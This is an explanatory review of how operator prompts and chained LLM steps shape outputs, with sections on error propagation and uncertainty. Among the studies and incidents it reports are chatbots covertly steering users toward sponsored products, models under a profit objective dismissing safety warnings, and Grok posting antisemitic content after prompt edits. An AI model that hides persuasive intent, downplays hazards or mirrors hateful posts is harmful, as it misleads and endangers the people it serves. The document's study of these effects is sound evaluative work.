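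### Thresholds and defaults

Many products rely on a model to decide whether something is serious enough to bring to a person's attention, as AI Consult does with its alerts to clinicians in Kenya. An operator can shift this threshold by accident or on purpose, as the invented clinic did when it asked for the higher rating in cases of doubt.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether a general business goal would have this effect. Eight models played a financial assistant at an invented manufacturer and reviewed documents with ambiguous warning signs. In one document, workplace safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the company's safety coordinator noted that they were still below the reporting threshold. Every document contained a similar reassurance from an expert inside the company.

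Some of the system prompts included a paragraph that made profitability the model's primary objective and warned against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones. In an experiment of 3,600 runs, this paragraph reduced the share of reports that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. Reports that simply accepted the expert's reassurance became 6.8 percentage points more common. Acceptance rose by more than 15 points for o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, but hardly changed for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.

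Over 99% of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the risks, with or without the profit goal. With the goal, though, models more often used financial arguments to dismiss a risk and less often used them to justify an investigation. They also rated the same risks as less severe. The study concludes that the goal changed how the models read the situation as well as what they recommended. The experiment can't separate these two effects, because each model gave its severity rating and its recommendation in the same output and may have kept them consistent.

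In a further test on four models, So removed the warning about both kinds of mistake and compared several objectives:

| Objective in the prompt | Change in reports accepting the reassurance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 |
| Sound business judgement | +7.2 |
| Alignment with stakeholders | +6.4 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
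| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

According to So, the direction of the objective drives the change. The table supports this only in part. "Reasonable diligence" hardly points towards profit, yet its effect is close to the others. The three changes between 6.1 and 6.4 points do, however, narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance. A safety objective made no measurable difference. If direction were the whole explanation, it should have made models less willing to accept the reassurance, unless they were already about as cautious as they could be. A plausible alternative is that almost any talk of business makes these models less cautious about borderline risks.

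Whether the result counts as an error depends on the reference used to judge it. In the experiment, So deliberately chose cases on which competent reviewers could disagree, and reports that every model flagged clear dangers regardless of the objective. Another document concerned a chemical whose eye-irritation score fell exactly between two hazard categories, and a board might reasonably not want to hear about it. The experiment shows that an ordinary phrase can move a threshold by a wide margin, but not where the threshold should be. The pattern also appeared in five other industries, including healthcare, where a missed warning usually does more harm than an unnecessary one.

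Defaults matter because few people change them. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium to cut long waits. It explained the change inside the product and later added notices and a visible selector. Most users stayed on medium even as complaints mounted, and the company reversed the decision in April. Users should be even less likely to change a default written into a system prompt than a setting like this one, since they have no selector to notice.

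### Sponsored products

Operators can also use the prompt to tell a model to promote certain products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect on 2,012 people, who each chose an e-book to receive. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be sponsored, without telling the participants.

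With search, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2% did. Because sponsorship was random, people indifferent to it would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time in either format. Placement in the search results raised the share above that by about 2 percentage points, and the chatbot's persuasion raised it by about 41.

Most participants did not notice. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly change the chatbot's success, and when the researchers instructed the model to hide its intent, fewer than 10% of people detected it. Choosing a free book is a low-stakes decision, and people might resist more when spending their own money or choosing a medicine. Even so, this is some of the strongest evidence that an operator's instruction can change what users do, because the experiment recorded people's choices as well as the model's responses.

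Users who suspect a sales pitch can counter it by asking for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated an earlier set of experiments on advertising in chatbots with twelve models, and added a user request of about thirty tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The request removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. Although operators outrank users, a request for a comparison may not conflict with an instruction to promote something, in which case the model can follow both. The exception was harmful sponsored products, for which the paper concludes that educating users is not a solution. Users also have to know to ask, and most of the people choosing e-books noticed nothing suspicious.

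### Two edits to Grok

Companies seldom explain how a prompt change affected a live product. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has done so twice, after public embarrassments in 2025 involving the Grok account that replies to users on the social network X.

For a few hours in May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt on May 14 that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The edit had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The incident shows that an instruction about one topic can change answers to unrelated questions.

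The July incident is more instructive because some of the instructions were ordinary. Grok posted antisemitic content and called itself "MechaHitler". The page *groks instructies* reproduces xAI's full explanation. Late on July 7, an update to software that feeds the account added outdated instructions to the prompt. The underlying model had not changed. The instructions were active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the account off.

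The company then tested the instructions and named three as responsible. One told the model that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two, which look harmless, asked it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI said they led the model to match whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. xAI did not give the results of its tests, so outsiders can't check how much each line contributed. Elon Musk said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). That is compatible with the company's account, since a model that mirrors every post will also comply with hateful ones.

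xAI says that it tests the account's system prompt before each release. But the software had attached the old instructions on the way to the model, so a review of the intended prompt would have missed them. A trace, the stored record of what each call actually received, would have shown the extra text.

### The case for operators

Operators also edit prompts to fix problems, though these edits get less attention than harmful ones. A few days after the MechaHitler episode, xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what the company or Musk had said on the topic. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, found the fix, a new line in the prompt that begins, "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". Editing a prompt is much faster than retraining a model, and the edit can be undone just as quickly, as Anthropic's four-day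 experiment with word limits shows.

Missing instructions also cause harm. Lin and colleagues cite a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for $1, and a customer service bot that made up a refund policy, for which a tribunal held the company responsible. They argue that explicit limits would have reduced the harm in both cases. Overall, their count favours operators, with about 32 protective entries for each problematic one.

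Operators can also argue that a model without instructions isn't neutral either. Six of the seven models that Bućan and colleagues tested leaned left economically and progressive socially by default. An operator who moves a model closer to the views of a product's users adds bias relative to that default but may remove bias relative to those users. A tutoring service for children and a reference tool for nurses need different answers to the same question about drug doses, and the developer can't supply both with one default.

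This defence is weak because good intentions in a prompt may not change the output much. When So kept the profit goal but spelled out the consequences of both missed hazards and false alarms, recommendations to tell the board recovered from 60.5% to 66.0%, still well short of the original 74.4%. Adding safety to a bare profit objective helped even less, reducing the rise in accepted reassurances from 8.3 points to 6.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone auditing only the wording would have classed both prompts as protective.

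## How an error passes from one step to the next

Good prompts at every step do not guarantee a good answer at the end of a chain. Suppose each of the invented clinic's four steps makes a serious error on 5% of messages. If the errors are independent and no step repairs an earlier one, the share of messages that end up wrong is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ = 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

where p is the error rate per step and k is the number of steps. At 1,000 messages a week, about 185 patients would get a flawed reply.

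*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves this formula for the number of steps at which a chain's chance of a flawless run drops to a chosen level s, which is ln(s) / ln(1 − p). The chance falls below one half at 14 steps with a 5% error rate per step and at 69 steps with a 1% rate, so a small improvement in each step makes a much longer chain practical.

Both formulas assume that an error, once made, stays. Let r be the share of inherited errors that each later step repairs. The share of messages that are wrong after step k is then

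eₖ = (1 − r) × eₖ₋₁ + p × (1 − eₖ₋₁)

The first term counts inherited errors that remain, and the second counts new errors in messages that were correct until then. If each later step at the clinic repairs half the errors it inherits, the final error rate is 8.7% instead of 18.5%.

| Steps | Wrong with no repair | Wrong if later steps repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.3% |
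| 3 | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 9.1% |

Without repair, the error rate climbs towards 100% as the chain gets longer, but with repair it levels off at p / (p + r), which is about 9% here.

The repair rate therefore matters more than the number of steps. A rate of one half is optimistic for this clinic, because the summary left out the tablets and the rating step cannot add them back.

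It is also doubtful that the steps fail independently. If every step fails on the same difficult 5% of messages, only 5% end up wrong, even if no errors are repaired. If the four steps fail on separate messages, 20% end up wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the simple formula only as a baseline, since dependence between steps can push the true figure well above or below it. The formula also counts every error as fatal, although losing the words "since yesterday" might not change a patient's rating.

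### A false figure in a financial report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed errors through a four-step chain that analyses company accounts. A research step extracts figures from a company's official filings. An analysis step calculates changes and ratios from those figures, a writing step turns them into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a review step checks the report for internal consistency. Only the research step receives the filings. Each later step gets the previous step's text, with no source or measure of confidence.

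For each of 140 questions, software altered two or three numbers in the research step's output, giving 346 planted errors. It moved money amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The paper illustrates the process with a slightly milder error in Boeing's cost of goods sold:

| Step | Form of the error |
|---|---|
| Research | A cost of $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion |
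| Analysis | "An 8.3% YoY increase" (YoY means year on year) |
| Writing | "Significant cost headwinds", with supply chain disruptions as the explanation |
| Review | Approval of a "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning" |

An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies that Boeing's costs were about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure is right, costs fell by 4%, and the report gives reasons for a rise that didn't happen.

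Singh and Pawar tested how easily a checker could find the errors at each point. They had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims without access to the filings, and they ran a simple program that compared the numbers with known reference values.

| Output of | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Research step | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analysis step | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writing step | 53.2% | 65.0% |
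| Review step | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The biggest drop in ease of checking comes at the first hand-off, where a raw figure becomes a ratio. A reader can look up a cost in a filing, but checking "8.3%" requires finding two years' figures and doing a division.

These rates are shares of all 346 errors, so a false figure that the writing step left out also counts as undetected. Such omissions were probably common, since only 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report when Singh and Pawar later ran the chain on a different model without any checks. Some of the fall in detection therefore reflects errors that disappeared, which is a good outcome, rather than errors that became harder to spot.

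A better model catches more of the errors. Given only the research step's output, Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of them and Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%. Both found altered percentages more easily than altered dollar amounts, because a large company's costs could plausibly be 13% higher than they are. Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling. It is unclear where that ceiling lies, since the best model already reaches 87%, but no model can check a plausible number against a filing it has not received.

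### Checks at each hand-off

The paper's main experiment compared three versions of the chain. The first had no checks, the second ran the number-matching program only on the final report, and the third ran it at every hand-off and attached a correction for the next step to use. Singh and Pawar call such a hand-off check a "boundary gate".

| | No check | Final check | Hand-off checks |
|---|---|---|---|
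| Planted errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The hand-off checks clearly worked, and all three together added only about 0.9 seconds. The comparison with the final check is less fair, because that check could flag an error but no later step remained to correct it. The final check left the report unchanged, so the 2.3-point difference between the first two columns can only be variation between runs. Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify", but the checks they compared also differed in whether they could change the report.

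A real product could block a faulty report or send it back for rewriting. In the earlier detection test, the program found 92% of the planted errors in the research step's output and 67% in the review step's output. A final check that found 67% of the errors might have removed many of them. Early checking is better, but probably by much less than the 42 points between the last two columns.

The same reasoning applies to the loss in quality. Singh and Pawar report a loss of 0.51 points relative to the version with a final check. But that version scored 0.28 points higher than the version without checks, even though the final check changed nothing, so a difference of that size can be noise. Relative to the version without checks, the loss is 0.23 points, which is within that noise.

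The reports themselves provide better evidence of a drawback. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next step removed the false number without replacing it with the correct one, leaving a gap. The quality score measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could outscore an accurate report with a gap in it.

### Why three checks did little better than one

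Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for predicting how many errors get through. Each hand-off has an escape rate, the share of errors that its check misses, and the formula multiplies the rates together:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

In their own data, at least one check caught 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% escaped every check, more than twice the predicted share.

Multiplying the rates assumes that each check misses errors independently of the others. The first check missed 85 of the 346 errors. If the second had caught its usual 51.7% of those, it would have found 44, but the second and third checks together found only five. All the checks ran the same program with the same tolerance, so if a figure's format made the program miss an error once, it probably did so again. An operator adding a second check would do better to choose a different kind than to repeat the first. A second model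 may not be different enough, since models from the same family tend to share errors.

The paper instead compares the predicted 10.6% with the 16.2% of errors that survived in the final reports, and attributes the gap to reformatted numbers. But the two percentages measure different things, because an error can escape every check and still not appear in the report if the writing step leaves it out.

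The escape rate of 89.3% at the last hand-off is also misleading, because it is a share of all 346 planted errors, including those that earlier steps had already removed. It does not mean, as Singh and Pawar conclude, that nearly 90% of the errors embedded in prose are beyond recovery. The last check caught 37 errors, or 10.7% of the total, but only about 85 (24.6%) were still in the text by then. If the 37 were among those 85, the check found over 40% of what was left. The first hand-off is still the best place for a single check, since the check there caught 75.4% of the errors.

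It is unclear how far these results apply to other products. The planted errors were large and numeric, and Singh and Pawar did not test changes below 5%, which their program would often miss. A clinic has no filing to check a statement like "two of her husband's tablets, maybe three" against. The researchers also did not test a chain that passes each figure in a labelled field with a citation, which might prevent some of the damage that the checks have to repair.

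### Chains that repair errors

The later steps of the financial chain had little chance of repairing anything, because they never saw the source. In a chain tested by Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, every step received the question as well as the earlier answers. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved the question with that proposal in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak arranged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations and tested them on 673 questions. The planner's error rate varied widely by task and model:

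| Planner | Exam questions | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13.4% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 28.6% | 11.0% |

Barrak concludes that the vast majority of unrecoverable failures began in this first step. Readers can check this for the exam questions using the published rates. (Barrak labels the repair rates as totals for all three tasks, but they match the exam questions exactly.) In 2,104 runs, the planner gave 377 wrong answers. Later steps corrected a wrong answer 179 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 30 times, which left 228 wrong at the end. Later steps introduced at most 30 of those 228 errors, so at least 198 began with the planner.

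The finding is limited because the "plan" is just a first answer, and Barrak's method attributes to the planner every question that all three steps got wrong. The executor and critic might have missed many of those questions even without the planner's wrong answer, in which case only a better first answer from another source would have corrected them.

Still, the same counts show that chains do not always make things worse. The share of wrong answers fell from 17.9% after the planner to 10.8% at the end. In terms of the repair formula, each later step corrected about 27% of the errors it received and spoiled roughly 1% of the correct answers. That correction rate is well below the one half assumed for the clinic, but the steps introduced so few new errors that the total still fell.

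Chaining steps improves only slightly on a single call to the best model. Gemini alone scored 92.4% on the exam questions, 84.5% on logic and 99.2% on code. Three Gemini steps with structured hand-offs scored 93.5%, 85.2% and 99.2%, a gain of three exam questions and two logic questions. Barrak reports that chaining costs roughly two to three times as much as a single call, with typical waits of 20 to 25 seconds in the heavier set-ups. The gain was larger for GPT-4o, whose exam score rose from 43.7% to 77.2% with three steps.

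Barrak credits the structured hand-offs, in which each step passes on its answer in a fixed format, with gains of up to 36 points over simpler chains. The largest gain was on the code questions, where the accuracy of a chain of three Claude steps rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. But 96% of Claude's first answers as planner in the structured chains were already correct, compared with 54% when it answered the same questions alone. Most of the improvement therefore came before any hand-off, and the planner's prompt is the most likely cause.

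The simple chains show that a later step can ruin good work. On the code questions, their scores depended almost entirely on which model came last: 99% with Gemini, 72% to 73% with GPT-4o and 61% to 64% with Claude. Gemini's answers were nearly perfect, but scores fell when a weaker model revised them. Even so, a simple chain of three GPT-4o steps beat a single GPT-4o call on all three tasks.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) also gave every step the original question and found that unsupported claims decreased along the chain. Their score for such claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 after the first step to 0.272 after the third. From one step to the next, 35.2% of the claims they tracked became correct, 19.4% moved closer to the facts, and 7.3% got worse.

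Some of this decline comes from the choice of models. Judging by the published averages, the main runs always used the same order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B, the model with the lowest score, last. But in runs with other orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 still finished at about 0.33, compared with 0.42 when GPT-5.3 went first. Revision itself seems to account for somewhat more than half of the improvement.

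It also removed some correct material. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, and 11.4% of claims disappeared. A more cautious text contains fewer unsupported claims partly because it contains fewer claims overall, and the loss outweighs the gain if a missing claim concerned a patient's medication.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

The repair rate can also fall during a run, because an error that stays in a model's context may make further errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for this:

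qₜ ≈ q × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

Here q is the error rate with a clean history, qₜ is the error rate at step t, and c is the strength of the effect. If q is 5% and c is 0.5, the error rate reaches about 17% by the fourth step. The paper presents the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

This effect does not change the 18.5% in the simple calculation, because a run with one error already counts as wrong. It does change the chance of recovery and the number of mistakes that someone has to correct.

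In the runs analyzed in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software engineering agents got a step wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. Across several kinds of task, 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake failed to solve the task.

Such a gap can appear even if errors never cause other errors. Suppose a tenth of tasks are hard and the rest are easy, and each step has a 50% chance of being wrong in a hard task and a 2% chance in an easy one, regardless of how earlier steps went. Across all tasks, a step will be wrong 37% of the time after a wrong step and less than 5% of the time after a correct one, because wrong steps occur mostly in hard tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that task difficulty may partly explain associations of this kind.

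Experiments that plant errors avoid the problem. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and tested whether the model added the next number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early error therefore did not automatically make later answers count as wrong.

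Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect, so conversation length was not the main cause of the drop. Larger models were no less affected by the errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict likely text also teaches it to continue a pattern of mistakes.

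Other studies have found similar effects with different tasks. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into a conversation as if the model had given them earlier, then asked the same question again. On spatial reasoning problems, accuracy fell by an average of 37% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When smaller models answered difficult science questions after a planted answer had been repeated ten times, 75% to 99% of their wrong answers were copies of it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a failed tool call in the context made small models more likely to repeat that call.

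It is less clear whether reasoning at length before answering solves the problem. It did in the running-total experiment, where Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models by showing them a failed attempt at the problem they had to solve. Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20 points, even though the models were told to check the attempt first. Stronger models lost less. On 13 hard competition problems, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7%, while the small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 18.8%. On another set of problems, GPT-5 lost nothing. The researchers chose problems that models sometimes get right and sometimes wrong, so the losses would probably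 be smaller on routine work.

The difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. A model keeping a running total can ignore its old mistakes, but a model reviewing a draft has to read it. A review step in a chain is closer to the second task. Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem, and new solutions to a number puzzle were still structured like the failed one. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own work, its accuracy declined over the rounds, while the accuracy of a majority vote among independent attempts improved.

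Removing the mistakes works better than warning about them. Sinha and colleagues got longer correct runs by showing models only the most recent turns, while prompts to double-check earlier answers had mixed results. Cheng and colleagues had models filter a failed draft down to its useful parts before trying again, which recovered much, but not always all, of the lost accuracy. They also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error. This helped with bad drafts but made the model worse at using good ones.

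A step also needs correct information to work from. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports a small experiment in which one model, Qwen3-8B, numbered a long series of records and the experimenter secretly added 10 to one of its counts. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When software supplied the true count before each new record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in every run. The clinic's nearest equivalent would be to give the rating step the patient's original message along with the summary.

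## How uncertainty is lost between steps

A step can pass on a guess without marking it as one. The next step then treats it as fact, and so do all the steps after that. The guess may well be the best answer available, rather than an error like the false figures in the financial chain, but nothing passed to the later steps shows that it might be wrong.

Suppose the invented clinic adds a step that names the patient's likely condition before another step rates the urgency. For one message, the new step gives condition A a probability of 0.6 and condition B a probability of 0.4. Urgent care is right with probability 0.9 if the patient has A and 0.2 if she has B. If the hand-off carries only "A", the rating step has every reason to put the probability that she needs urgent care at 0.9. If both conditions survive the hand-off, the figure is

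(0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62

Neither step has made a mistake in the usual sense, because A was the more likely condition and 0.9 is the right figure for A. But out of 100 patients like this one, 62 need urgent care, and the service behaves as if 90 do.

The distortion can also make the estimate too low. If the probabilities are swapped, so that B is the likelier condition at 0.6, a hand-off that carries only "B" gives a 0.2 probability of needing urgent care, while keeping both conditions gives 0.48. A clinic that calls everyone at 0.3 or above would use the lower estimate and call none of these patients, although almost half of them need urgent care.

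Keeping every possibility open solves the problem, but the number of runs grows quickly. The rating step would have to run once for A and once for B. With two possibilities at each of three hand-offs, the last step runs eight times, and with ten possibilities at each, it runs 1,000 times. Many methods therefore carry forward a summary of the doubt, usually a single number, but this also loses information. A nurse who sees only "0.62" cannot tell that the answer to one question, which separates A from B, would move the figure to 0.9 or 0.2.

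### What can change at a hand-off

Xia and colleagues, whose survey supplied the example of the contractor's laptop, describe any expression of doubt by five features: the signal itself, its subject, its purpose, the place that holds it, and the party whose doubt it expresses, paired with the party that acts on it. They also distinguish three levels at which a signal can have its effect: inside a single request to a model, between the components of a system, and out among people. In the laptop example, the features change as follows:

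| | Inside the request | Between components | Out to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The model's confidence while drafting | A score for the draft | A warning that the policy on contractors looks incomplete |
| Subject | The draft | The draft | Whether there is enough information to decide |
| Purpose | Steering the draft | Choosing the software's next action | Informing the employee's judgement |
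| Place | The model | The system's records | The employee's screen |
| Whose doubt | The model's | The model's | The system's |
| Who acts | The model | The software | The employee |

Xia and colleagues count three changes at the last crossing, but in their notation all five features change. If such warnings accumulate, a reviewer may later count them and doubt the whole service rather than one answer.

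A signal can also reach the next step and still mislead because its meaning has changed. The clinic's extraction step might report 95% confidence that it copied the patient's words correctly, and the rating step might treat that as 95% confidence that her statement is accurate, even though she wrote "maybe three" tablets. A probability of 0.6 might become "probably" in the summary, which the next step might treat as 0.8. The clinic might also start with a score that only decides which messages a nurse reviews first, and later use it as a cutoff for automatic replies. A cutoff needs scores that correspond to actual levels of risk, whereas sorting only needs riskier messages to score higher.

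The survey's most useful point is that better calibration at each step would not fix any of these. It is less helpful on how much they matter in practice, since it classifies mechanisms from the literature and does not measure how often meanings shift in working products. Xia and colleagues also point out that more detailed signals are harder to pass between components. Almost any software can store a single score, but a list of possible conditions with a probability for each needs a field that the next step can use.

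### Weighing and splitting the doubt

An early attempt to carry doubt through a whole run was SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation), from 2024. It takes an uncertainty score uₜ from each step and adds them up with weights:

U = Σ wₜ × uₜ

The weight wₜ depends on the situation at that step, so doubt at a critical moment counts for more. At the clinic, doubt about which tablets a patient took should weigh more than doubt about what she was lifting. A statistical model has to learn the weights. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) object in *UProp* that learning them requires correct answers from the same kind of task, which an operator may not have. They also want a principled account of how doubt passes from one step to the next, instead of learned weights.

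Their own method divides the doubt at each step into two parts. Intrinsic uncertainty is the doubt that remains once all earlier decisions are fixed. Extrinsic uncertainty is inherited: it exists because the earlier decisions could have gone differently. Both are amounts of entropy, a measure of how spread out the possible decisions are. Entropy is zero if the model always decides the same way, and one bit if it is equally likely to choose either of two options. With x for the original task and yₜ for the decision at step t,

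H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + Σ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The left side is the total uncertainty about decision t. The first term on the right is the intrinsic part. The sum covers every earlier step i, and each of its terms is the mutual information, the amount by which learning decision i reduces the uncertainty about decision t, given the decisions in between.

In the clinic example, suppose the model names condition A on 60% of runs and B on 40%, then rates the message urgent on 90% of runs after A and 20% of runs after B. The total uncertainty in the rating is 0.96 bits, of which 0.57 are intrinsic and 0.39 inherited. Someone who looked only at the rating step after it received "A" would find 0.47 bits, about half the total.

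Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would mean exploring every combination of earlier decisions, and the number of combinations explodes as before. UProp instead estimates it from samples. By default, it draws ten decisions at each step, continues from one of them, and repeats the whole run ten times. The estimate is based on how much the other decisions at an earlier step differ from the one it followed, measured by a simple text comparison. It does not account for whether those differences matter later. If A and B called for exactly the same urgency, the true inherited uncertainty would be zero, but UProp's estimate would still be above zero.

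The intrinsic parts, summed over all steps, already equal the entropy of the whole run. Duan and colleagues add the inherited parts as well and treat the total, before a correction for length, as that entropy. In the clinic example, the intrinsic parts are 0.97 bits for the condition and 0.57 for the rating, or 1.54 in all. UProp's sum would be 1.93, because it counts the inherited 0.39 twice. The sum may still be a good warning sign, since for that purpose it only has to be higher for riskier runs.

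The researchers tested UProp using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3, UProp scored 0.771 on tasks in a Linux operating system, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven simpler methods, which averages the entropy of the separate steps. On questions that require several Wikipedia searches, the scores were 0.628 and 0.593. The gains are modest, the tests were small (144 tasks and 200 questions), and the results have no error bars.

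Part of the paper's case for inherited doubt is that removing it lowered the Linux scores by 4.4 to 6.7 points. But the version without it also scored three points lower, on average, than a method that simply averages the entropy of the steps. UProp's 2.3-point gain over that simple average is the fairer estimate of what it adds.

At its default settings, UProp generates 400 outputs for a four-step chain instead of four, which is a lot of computation for a product that handles many messages. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that sampling may cause delays in real use, although UProp still beat the simpler methods in most of their tests when it used fewer samples.

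### A confident last step with an inherited error

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, avoid the repeated runs. Their method follows a single run and updates one number at each step, an estimate of the probability that the step's output is wrong. For a simple chain the rule is

rₜ = 1 − (1 − uₜ) × (1 − αₜ × rₜ₋₁)

where uₜ is the step's own doubt, rₜ₋₁ is the doubt accumulated up to the previous step, and αₜ is the degree to which the step accepted what it received. A step with several inputs gets one more factor for each.

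This formula is close to the repair formula for the clinic's errors, with 1 − α in place of the repair rate. If every step accepts everything, it becomes the formula for a chain that never repairs anything. Its values come from the run in progress, whereas the repair formula uses averages over many runs.

One of the paper's examples shows a hedge disappearing. The question concerns 36 penguins sunbathing. One-third swim away, "another one-third" go into a cave, and the model has to say how many are left. The answer is 12. Four steps worked on it in turn:

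| Step | Own doubt | Acceptance of the previous output | Accumulated doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.15 | – | 0.15 |
| Critic | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.773 |
| Refiner | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.787 |
| Solver | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.738 |

The planner was right. The critic suggested that the second third "could refer to" the 24 penguins still there, but reported a lot of doubt about this reading. The refiner wrote the suggestion into the plan and dropped the "could". The solver followed that plan, found the steps consistent, and answered 16 with a doubt of only 0.10. The doubt accumulated across the steps was 0.738, which would have been high enough to flag the answer.

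Acceptance is the weak point in principle, because the model itself rates it from 0 to 1 after writing its output. The ratings are informative, though. Liu and colleagues found that when a step had received a wrong answer from another step, it repeated the error 5% of the time if its acceptance rating was in the lowest range and 97% of the time if the rating was in the highest. Yet the method hardly depends on these ratings. Fixing acceptance at 1 for every step lowered AUROC by less than 0.02 in eight of nine tests and by 0.044 in the ninth. Most of the benefit apparently comes from adding up the doubt, with or without the acceptance ratings.

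The method can start from any estimate of a step's own uncertainty. Liu and colleagues tested it with the confidence a model reports when prompted and with the probability it assigned to the words it generated. The tests covered school mathematics, medical exam questions and short programs, using four open models and three ways of connecting the steps. Adding uncertainty inherited from earlier steps raised the AUROC for the final answer in 67 of 72 comparisons. Three of the five drops came from the largest model, Qwen3-14B, so it is unclear how well the gains will hold for larger models. Some scores also remained close to chance. For the smallest model on the mathematics questions, the AUROC based on reported confidence rose from 0.466 to 0.501 in a four-step chain.

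The results for Qwen3-8B on medical questions, again in a chain of four steps, are among the best, and they come with timings:

| Method | AUROC | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities, last step only | 0.754 | 1.1 |
| The same with PropUQ-MAS | 0.842 | 1.3 |
| Stated confidence, last step only | 0.600 | 4.1 |
| The same with PropUQ-MAS | 0.791 | 4.3 |
| UProp | 0.650 | 11.3 |
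| MATU, which compares several complete runs | 0.718 | 41.4 |

The extra 0.2 seconds is a small delay. The comparison with UProp deserves less weight, because no official code was available and Liu and colleagues wrote their own version. Their version did worse than the word probabilities of the last step alone, while UProp did no worse than that baseline on average in either of its own main tests.

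AUROC measures only whether wrong answers score higher than right ones, so a value of 0.738 does not mean a 74% chance of error. The paper's other measure, which gives a method credit for rejecting wrong answers first, also measures only this ranking. The rule also assumes that a step's own errors are independent of those it inherits, but the researchers concede that misleading input can make a step more likely both to err and to accept what it has received.

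### How far to trust a confidence score

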